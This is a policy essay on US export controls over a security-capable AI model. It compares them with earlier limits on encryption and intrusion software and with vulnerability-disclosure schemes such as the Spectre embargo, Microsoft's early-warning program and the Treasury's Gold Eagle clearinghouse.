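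On balance, the government had a sound claim to control who handles the parameters but a weak claim to control ordinary use. Congress could strengthen the weak claim. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The vote was 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that BIS does not have this power yet. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and even if it became law, Commerce would have to show that the model was a controlled item.

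### The November rule on chips

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated remote use of chips, but not of models. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), the rule aims to close this loophole in the existing restrictions.

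Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. A company counts if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together.

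The licence is for the chips, and the remote customer only determines whether the exporter needs one. BIS therefore did not have to claim that renting computing power is itself an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. The rule also formally removed the category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model parameters. The regulations now contain less about AI models than they did in June, and it remains unsettled whether a foreigner who types a question to an American model receives an export.

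The chip rule shows that BIS can move quickly and still publish its terms. Any company can read the threshold and work out whether it is affected. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Notice was still limited, because the rule was binding before anyone outside the government could comment on it. Morrison Foerster also thinks that some of BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

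### Notice and appeal

Anthropic knew before 12 June that officials were worried, because they had asked it to hold the models back. It says it had received only verbal evidence by the time it shut the models off. Its customers learned of the problem when the models stopped working.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the evidence behind the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies.

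Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered some of these questions at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). No interagency review had taken place, and he said the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. Kessler's comparison of the letter with a licence did not settle the lawmakers' question about emerging technologies. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of Commerce does such evaluations.

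Kessler also explained what might happen to a developer that ignored the voluntary process in the June executive order, saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His remark supports the critics who call that process voluntary in name only. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies are increasingly set in private letters to single companies rather than in rules for everyone.

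The only publicly known lawsuit against the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. The American company, which had employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under export law. Legion would have faced an obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

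Legion dropped the suit once it could use the model again. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge ruled on that question, so Commerce can use the same legal theory again.

A court did examine the government's evidence in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain in February and March. The government had to submit the record behind its decision, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A similar review of the export order might have shown whether officials had compared Fable 5 with other models before they acted.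 But the Pentagon case took about six months to reach that point, longer than Mythos 5's lead over free models lasted.

Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to pass such a statute. Officials could still act as quickly as they did with the June letter if each order lasted only two weeks unless they gave written reasons and persuaded an independent reviewer to extend it.

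## What did earlier export controls on security software do?

Before the June 2026 letters, the United States had already used export law on security software twice. In the 1990s it limited the strength of encryption that American companies could sell abroad, which left a weakness that still endangered Americans 15 years after the government had dropped most of the limits. After 2013 it tried to control the export of tools for breaking into computers. The first draft of that rule would have hindered the people who repair software, and a revised version did not take effect until almost seven years later.

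### Strong encryption at home, weak encryption abroad

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption exports under the Munitions List, which also covers weapons. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so officials readily approved only products with short keys. Software companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape, which then made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad.

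A key is a string of bits, each a one or a zero, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the encryption method has no other flaw, an attacker has to try the keys one by one. The table is based on a computer that tests a billion keys a second.

| | 40-bit key | 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Possible keys | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| Time for one computer to try them all | 18 minutes | 10^22 years |
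| Time for a million computers | A thousandth of a second | 10^16 years |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old, so ordinary computers could not break the longer key this way. Even with the much slower computers of 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The export version therefore protected messages from casual snoopers, but not from a university department, let alone a government.

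### Bernstein and the relaxation of 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. His executive order (*Title 3 CFR 13026*) let Commerce consider whether foreign companies already sold comparable products, but Commerce was "not required to issue licenses" for that reason. In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5, pointing out that other models could find the same flaws. The 1996 order shows that the government has long wanted to be free to reject this argument.

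The Commerce Department's new rule allowed companies to export 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop products that would let the authorities recover users' keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

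Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein was challenging the rules in court. As a graduate student in California, he had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that courts almost never reviewed export decisions unless someone claimed a violation of constitutional rights. Bernstein claimed that the rules violated his freedom of speech.

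A district judge ruled for Bernstein in August 1997 but suspended her order while the government appealed. In May 1999 the Court of Appeals agreed that source code, as cryptographers use it, is a form of expression. It held that requiring a licence before publication was an unlawful prior restraint, or censorship in advance. The court withdrew that ruling in September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Before the rehearing, the government announced that it would change the rules, and in January 2000 Commerce exempted publicly available encryption source code from licensing. It also relaxed the rules for mass-market software. Bernstein continued his case, but the district judge dismissed it in 2003 because the government no longer threatened to prosecute him.

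Both Bernstein's case and Legion's 2026 suit over Fable 5 ended without a binding ruling because the government changed course first. Bernstein's argument would help some AI developers more than others. A company that publishes a model's parameters can compare itself to a programmer who publishes code, though people can't read billions of parameters the way they read source code. The argument would be less useful to a bank that wants to use Mythos, because the bank isn't trying to publish anything.

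### How the weak keys came back in 2015

After 2000, companies could sell strong encryption almost everywhere, but many left the export option in their software so it would still work with older programs. In March 2015, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and IMDEA revealed FREAK, an attack that exploited the export option.

A browser and a website start a secure connection by agreeing on a type of encryption. An attacker who controls the network between them, such as a café's Wi-Fi, can change the browser's request for normal encryption into a request for the export kind. If the website's server still supports the old option, it replies with a 512-bit RSA key, which is short for an RSA key, though these work differently from the keys in the table. The browser should reject a key it did not request, but CERT Coordination Center warned in *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade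 RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) that some programs accepted it. The attacker can then split a large number in the key into its two prime factors and use them to read the traffic.

Export-grade encryption turned out to be more dangerous than specialists had thought, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015). They had believed that almost no servers still offered it and that breaking a new key for every connection would take too much work. But servers often kept the same weak key until they restarted, which they rarely did, so an attacker could break it once and reuse the result. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the key used by the National Security Agency's website for about $100. This let them insert content into the site, but not enter the agency's network.

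A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It also forced connections down to export strength, but through Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line. The method relies on a large prime number, and most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computation on that prime, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute, according to a summary of the research on Packet Storm. The slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* report that 10% of popular sites were vulnerable to FREAK and 8% to Logjam. A third attack in March 2016, DROWN, affected 25%.

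The weak option existed because of the export rules. The government had meant to weaken only foreigners' encryption, but American websites became vulnerable too because they had to support foreign browsers. The rules were not the only cause, since programmers had written the faulty checks and administrators could have switched off the old options years earlier. The attacks required control of the network, so Virus Bulletin thought FREAK suited intelligence services better than ordinary criminals.

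### How the 2013 control caught security research

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each state then puts the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the group added tools connected with "intrusion software" to its lists. The main target was the spyware that companies sell to governments, sometimes called "state trojans", according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015).

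A program counted as intrusion software if it met two conditions. First, it had to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus software, or defeat a computer's protective measures. Second, it had to extract or change data, or make another program run instructions supplied from outside. Spyware fits this definition well, but so do many of the exploits that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real.

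The states controlled the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it. They chose not to control the software itself, because a victim who carried an infected laptop across a border might then have broken the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft American rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), expressly included penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" in the controlled categories.

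Under the draft, an American researcher who found a way out of Firefox's protective isolation could have needed a licence to explain it privately to an engineer in Berlin, because the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might also have needed one to tell a German engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa, because the deemed-export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export. But export law does not cover published information, so the researcher could have posted everything online without a licence. The draft would therefore have burdened coordinated disclosure, which protects users, while leaving publication that also informs attackers unrestricted.

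The draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Officials would have refused licences by default for any product that supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine. They could also have asked to see the relevant source code. BIS admitted in the draft that it did not know how the rule would affect business, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research.

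The US draft received almost 300 comments. Companies, trade associations and universities objected that the definitions covered far more than intended, that licensing would burden ordinary defensive work and that the control on technology could cripple research. Even Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, wanted clearer protection for researchers. The United States dropped the draft and went back to the other Wassenaar states to renegotiate. The EU had already adopted the original wording in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015).

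### The 2017 exemptions and the American rule of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three changes that the states agreed on in December 2017. The states narrowed the control on operating tools to cover only "command and control", a phrase that fits malicious use better. They excluded programs that only deliver ordinary updates. They also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

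Both exemptions apply only if the recipient is responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair. The researcher could now write to the engineer in Berlin without a licence, but might still need one to share the same method with a friend at another company who studies browsers out of general interest.

BIS put the new text into American law in October 2021, together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, after BIS had postponed it by 45 days to give companies time to prepare. Under ACE, an exporter can send the controlled tools to most of the world without applying for a licence. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* gives the conditions in force in August 2026, which produce results like these:

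| Recipient of a hacking tool | Does ACE allow the export? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | No |
| A government agency in China | No |
| A bank, insurer or hospital in China | Yes |
| Another private company in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A private company in Germany | Yes |

An exporter can never use ACE if it has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

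The rule favours banks, insurers and hospitals, which makes sense because they need protection and seldom spy for governments. But it treats a utility as part of the government if the state owns as little as 25% of it. Taiwan is on a list of countries whose government bodies face restrictions, so an American firm could send a tool to a private bank in Taipei without a licence but would need one to send it to Taipower, the state-owned electricity company. Taipower has at least as much reason to fear an attack. Taiwan's national incident response team can receive such tools under a separate exception.

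Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* describes ACE as intended to allow most exports to most users, while DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes it as so dependent on the facts of each case that it helps only a narrow group. Both may be right, since an exporter may qualify but still have to pay a lawyer to find out. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 more licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour, at a total cost of $2,520 for filling in the forms alone. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody gave BIS an alternative estimate.

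BIS received only twelve comments this time, which suggests that renegotiation had met most of the objections. It rejected two that remained in its final rule (Federal Register, 2022). Some commenters wanted wider exemptions, but BIS thought that much of the sharing they had in mind was already outside the controls. Another warned that before speaking to foreign bug hunters, companies would have to check whether each one worked for a government. BIS accepted that they would sometimes have to do this, but thought the checks were necessary to keep hostile governments from getting the tools through intermediaries.

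The final rule also added ACE's ban on unauthorised use to the encryption exception. Hacking tools that contain encryption often fall under the older encryption controls instead of the new ones, so a seller could otherwise have avoided the ban by adding encryption to a product.

### Did the control reduce sales to abusive governments?

Individual cases show that the control gave governments power over spyware companies, but they don't show that it reduced total sales. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company, after leaked files showed that its customers had included Sudan and Ethiopia. In 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers of FinFisher, a Munich spyware maker, with selling to Turkey without a licence. Both actions came after the sales, and it is hard to know how many deals companies abandoned because they expected to be refused a licence.

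Export licensing can stop only the sales that the licensing government wants to stop. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but largely follows its lists. Its government approved exports of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Researchers later found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and dissidents in several countries.

The American rule also leaves gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not control exploits themselves as cybersecurity items, and its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains that its regulations cover goods, software and technology but not services. A company that broke into phones from its own servers and sold only the stolen messages might therefore avoid this rule, although separate rules on military items could still apply. There is stronger public evidence that the 2015 draft threatened to harm defenders than that the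 controls reduced abuse.

### Downloaded programs and hosted models

A company that exported an encryption program or a hacking tool in 2000 usually lost control of it on delivery. The customer could copy it, change it or use it for another purpose, so officials had to assess the customer in advance. A developer that hosts an AI model on its own servers can keep monitoring how customers use it after granting them access.

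| | Downloaded program | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier see how people use it? | Usually not | Yes, if it keeps the data | Not on users' own machines |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the supplier correct a mistake for everyone? | Only if users install the update | Yes | Only if users switch to a new version |

A bad restriction on a hosted model is easier to undo because the provider controls every copy. When the government lifted its June order, Anthropic could turn Fable 5 back on for everybody, whereas web servers were still offering export-grade keys in 2015. The same control also makes it tempting to restrict too much, because a hosted model can be switched off for everyone in one evening, which no official could have done with a browser in the 1990s.

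Even when Mythos is hosted, an exploit it writes is as hard to take back as any downloaded program once the user has saved it. Monitoring may come too late to stop the first exploit, though it can prevent later ones.

BIS's 2022 guidance on hosted software does not fit well with the June letters. A penetration tester asked about testing foreign clients' systems with software that stayed on a server in the United States, and BIS answered that this was not an export. That case is much like an American security firm running Mythos for a hospital in Lyon and sending the hospital a report. It is less like direct access, where a French user operates the tool by typing instructions to the model. The answer supports treating a supervised service more leniently than direct use.

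An open-weight model is much closer to the encryption programs of the 1990s. No government could recall Kimi K3.1 Pro once Moonshot had published it, and an American export rule would not have bound a Chinese company releasing its own work. American export law generally exempts published software. If that exemption covers model parameters, a developer could need a licence to give a model to one foreign hospital but not to publish it for everyone, including attackers. Congress or BIS could write a special rule for parameters, but that rule would probably face a court challenge like Bernstein's.

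### Lessons for rules on AI models

A definition based on what a tool can do will include defenders' tools, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A rule for "any model that can write a working exploit" would repeat the error of 2013 by covering most leading models. An equally broad access mandate, such as a duty to supply "any tool that finds vulnerabilities", might force a company to hand over its most dangerous attack software. ACE's test of whether the system's owner has given permission is a better basis for a rule. It is also easier to apply to a hosted model, whose developer can ask for proof of permission and check the logs, than to a program that the exporter can't monitor after delivery.

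Exemptions work better when defenders help to write them. BIS asked researchers about the effects only after it had agreed the text with 40 other countries, and then needed two years of talks to change it. The result still handles state-owned utilities badly. Anyone drafting a list of organisations entitled to AI tools could avoid some of these problems by first asking power companies and hospitals who owns them, who repairs their systems and which foreign suppliers they share findings with.

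International agreements also take far longer to take effect than a head start lasts. The Wassenaar states adopted the control in December 2013, and the American version took effect 99 months later. Glasswing's first partners had about seven months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. A treaty that names particular models or abilities would be out of date before most countries had put it into law, so an agreement would have to set rules that don't depend on them, such as how allies give notice before cutting off access.

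Export law can forbid or permit a sale, but it does not make anyone sell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* states that a licence exception "allows you to export" under stated conditions. ACE lets an American company send a hacking tool to a hospital in Shanghai, but the company may still refuse. Even if Commerce had exempted ENISA from the June order on the first day, Anthropic could have kept the agency waiting until September. An exception for allied defenders would remove a legal obstacle to supplying them, but a duty to supply them would have to come from another law.

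## What do systems for sharing vulnerability information show?

Security specialists were restricting information about vulnerabilities long before AI models could find them. Anyone who learns early of an unpatched vulnerability can prepare for it or exploit it, so software makers and governments have had to decide whom to tell, when and on what terms. Their experience suggests that the people who write patches should hear first and that most others need only brief advance notice. It also suggests that a company's promise of secrecy gives little protection if its government can demand the information. When many organisations use the same software, sharing findings and patches can provide most of the benefit of sharing a restricted model, but it does not help with a program that only one organisation has.

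### How an embargo works

The embargo in coordinated disclosure gives a software maker time to write a patch before attackers hear of the flaw. Its deadline also pressures slow makers, because the finder will publish even if there is no patch. Some makers still lack a proper channel for receiving reports. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four international partners published guidance on setting one up, which Jamison (2026) describes in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

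An embargo is harder to run when several companies have to repair the same flaw. If one publishes its patch on Monday and another needs until Friday, attackers can study the first patch and attack the second company's customers. All the companies therefore need to know early and publish together, and somebody has to decide which companies to tell. Telling each extra company raises the risk of a leak, but a company left out will have no patch ready on publication day.

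The distributors that package Linux for users have long shared vulnerability information through a private mailing list, which allows embargoes of up to 14 days. To join, a distributor needs a public record of fixing security problems quickly for at least a year, and somebody known in the community has to vouch for it. The criteria and the members' names are public, so a rejected distributor can see what it lacks. The federal framework for choosing trusted partners for AI models gives applicants neither criteria nor a list of members.

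### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. The guesses leave traces that a malicious program can measure to read data it should not see, such as passwords. On a cloud server, where many customers share a processor, one customer might read another's data. Other researchers independently found the same flaws, which became known as Spectre and Meltdown.

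No company could repair the flaws alone. Chip makers had to change the code built into their processors, and operating system makers had to change how their systems handle memory. The companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Horn's report. Microsoft, Amazon and Google used the time to prepare their cloud services. The flaws became public on 3 January because Linux developers work in public, and outsiders had noticed unusual changes to the code.

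Smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws when the public did. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of Joyent, one of these companies, complained that others had a six-month head start. According to the Wall Street Journal, Intel also did not tell the US government beforehand, although it had told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel had reason to tell them, since Lenovo makes computers and Alibaba runs a large cloud service. But telling them meant that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws before the US government, though no evidence emerged that it did.

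The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates disclosures like this one, had no advance notice. It first advised the public to replace the processor, but soon changed this to installing updates, which was more practical. An organisation that advises the public evidently needs some warning, even if it will not write patches.

Still, nobody is known to have used these flaws in an attack before 3 January, so the secrecy achieved its main purpose. But it left the excluded companies to rush their work. Early notice also did not guarantee good repairs. On 22 January, Intel told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

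The excluded companies could have had a shorter warning at little risk. Suppose every company that knows a secret has the same small chance of leaking it on any given day. Ten companies that keep it for 200 days are then about as likely to leak it as 400 companies that hear five days before the patch, because both add up to 2,000 company-days. But a leak from the larger group would give attackers 40 times less time on average, two and a half days instead of 100. Intel could not have written its repairs in five days, but Joyent could have used five days to plan how to restart its servers.

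The calculation treats leaks as accidents. A dishonest member, or one whose government demands the information, will pass it on every time.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has run the Microsoft Active Protections Program since 2008. It gives many security companies technical details of flaws between about a day and two weeks before the patches come out. The companies use the details to teach their antivirus programs and firewalls to recognise attacks. This also helps many organisations outside the program. For example, a small business that uses a member's antivirus program gets some protection even if it is slow to install the patch.

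Microsoft has repeatedly suspected members of leaking. In 2012, after attack code based on Microsoft's sample appeared online, the company expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In 2021, attackers widely exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, just before the patch was released, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked details of the flaws.

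In July 2025 attackers began using flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, the day before the company released its first patches. They broke into more than 400 organisations, including the US nuclear weapons agency, and Microsoft linked early attacks to groups based in China. The timing suggested a leak from the program, but nobody has publicly proved one. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May, so the attackers may have learned of them another way, or they may have found them on their own. The first patches were also incomplete, which helped later attackers get around them.

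Bloomberg reported that August that Microsoft had stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general written description when the patch comes out. The new rule is fairer than expelling every Chinese member, and it addresses the actual danger, a legal duty to report that no confidentiality agreement can override. However, those companies' customers get protection later. Anthropic looks at the same danger when it considers an applicant's legal environment, but removing the dangerous part of a model's abilities is harder than shortening a report.

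### Voluntary sharing in the United States

American industries have shared warnings through sector centres since the late 1990s. A bank that spots a new attack can tell the financial sector's centre, which warns other members without naming the bank. These centres suit organisations too small to have their own analysts, but they cost money to run. The centre for state and local governments lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging for membership, which is hardest on towns with the least money.

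Companies have legal reasons not to share information about vulnerabilities. A firm that reports a weakness may give its customers grounds to sue, and competitors that exchange information may appear to be colluding. Congress addressed both problems in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that a company sharing threat information under the Act is protected from lawsuits and antitrust liability, and that the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure rules. Sharing is voluntary, but companies must remove personal information first.

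CISA runs a free system, Automated Indicator Sharing, for exchanging signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. The figures below come from an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants outside the federal government | 252 | 117 | 71 | 87 |
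| All participants | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Indicators and defensive measures shared | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, which supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. The collapse in 2022 happened mainly because one federal agency, which had shared about nine million indicators, stopped taking part. The private participants that auditors interviewed found the system useful, but the auditors approached 135 participants and only 10 replied.

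Legal protection alone does not keep a public system well supplied. The Act's protections applied throughout these years, so fear of lawsuits can't explain why two-thirds of the participants left. The auditors criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit new participants. A company also has little reason to contribute when it can receive everyone else's warnings for free. Sharing may not have fallen overall, though, because companies could have moved to sector centres or commercial services.

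Congress has since let the Act's protections lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and for a few days from 31 January 2026. The current extension ends on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not support a long extension unless it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

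Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thinks the uncertainty may have put off organisations that had not yet started sharing. He also said that CISA now issues fewer alerts because it has less money and fewer staff. The lapses are weak evidence of what would happen if the Act ended permanently, because they were short and companies expected Congress to renew it.

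### Compulsory reporting

China and the EU require some companies to report flaws. The United States has passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks, but the law's detailed rule is a year late and has been under White House review since 1 October, according to Bureaucracy Times.

| | Who reports | What they report | First deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
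| US Act of 2015 | Any company that wishes to | Signs of attacks and defensive measures | None | Government and other companies |
| US incident law of 2022, not yet in force | Operators of critical infrastructure | Serious attacks and ransom payments | 72 hours for attacks, 24 for payments | CISA |
| China's rule of 2021 | Makers of software and network equipment | Flaws in their products | 48 hours | Industry ministry |
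| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Flaws that attackers are already using, and severe incidents | 24 hours | A national response team and ENISA |

China's rule took effect in September 2021. It covers flaws that no attacker knows about and nobody has fixed. It also forbids sharing details of unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found in 2023 that reports reach bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably helped Chinese state groups use more zero-days. Microsoft inferred this from timing, since outsiders cannot trace a particular attack to a particular report, but the rule clearly gives the Chinese state the opportunity to use reported flaws in attacks.

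The industry ministry has also shown that it expects to hear about flaws early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used free logging program. The engineer followed normal coordinated disclosure and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the program. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly. A Chinese researcher who finds such a flaw now has reason to tell the ministry at the same time as the maintainers, before it is fixed.

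The EU's reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, is narrower. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and fuller information within 72 hours. It has 14 days after a fix is available to send a final report. The national team normally passes the information to its counterparts in other affected member states, but may delay this for security reasons. These reports reveal less to attackers than China's do, because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw. Even so, dozens of security specialists objected in 2023 that the EU would create a collection of unpatched flaws that spies could steal or governments could misuse.

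The EU duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so it does not apply to most of what Mythos finds. Another duty in the Cyber Resilience Act may matter more from December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source one, will have to tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. A company that scans its product with a restricted model could then no longer fix a flaw in its own copy of an open-source component without telling the volunteers who maintain it.

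### What Glasswing partners could tell others

Anthropic at first required Glasswing partners to keep their discoveries confidential. It said partners had asked for this, and they had good reason to, since a list of flaws in a bank's own systems would help thieves. But the rule also covered flaws in software that other organisations used, so a small group of large companies might know of dangers to everyone else.

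Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on vulnerability reporting by partners less than two months after the project began. The people partners may now tell include security teams at other companies, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Partners must follow responsible disclosure practices, so they still can't publish an unfixed flaw whenever they like.

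The change allows partners to share but does not require it. A bank that finds a flaw in a common database program will want to tell the maker, because only the maker can repair it. The bank has less reason to spend staff time explaining a temporary workaround to rival banks. Gottheimer demanded the removal of a barrier, but the record of Automated Indicator Sharing suggests that removing barriers does not by itself produce much sharing.

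A duty to share every finding immediately would also make each recipient check the findings that nobody had verified first. Cloudflare, one of the partners, warned that Mythos Preview still raised many false alarms that people had to check, especially in programs written in C and C++.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July with help from CISA and the Pentagon. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive reports and rank them by priority.

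Gold Eagle, the Trump administration's clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, receives reports through VINCE, a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center, which had no advance warning of Spectre. Gold Eagle is supposed to check the reports and remove duplicates. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws are most urgent and help to fix them. At the launch, administrators were still building a way to send findings to the organisations concerned without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The clearinghouse was also meant to look for flaws using closed models such as Mythos, so that organisations without access to those models could benefit from the government's access.

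A month later, specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that Gold Eagle could handle many reports. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. Most people who find vulnerabilities will also continue to report them directly to the software's maker. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at a company that secures AI-written code, thought the government should rebuild CISA instead, because private companies were already coordinating well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have started their own schemes. Some of these critics work for companies that offer similar services, but the shortage of analysts is consistent with Anthropic's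 own backlog of unchecked findings.

Moussouris also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals. The damage from a breach would depend on how long each flaw stays there. If Gold Eagle receives reports of 100 serious flaws a month and software makers take three months to repair each one, the store holds about 300 usable flaws. If repairs take two weeks, it holds about 50. Faster repairs would therefore reduce the damage from a breach as well as protect the software, while collecting more reports would make the store a better target.

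The critics saw more promise in telling organisations which patches to install first. The government knows which industries hostile states are targeting, but software makers often don't. A water company that can't update its pumps until the next shutdown may find advice on blocking the attack in the meantime more useful than the patch. WaterISAC, the American water sector's sharing centre, has joined Gold Eagle and plans to pass relevant information to its members, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. Utilities that could never run Mythos might get some of its benefits this way.

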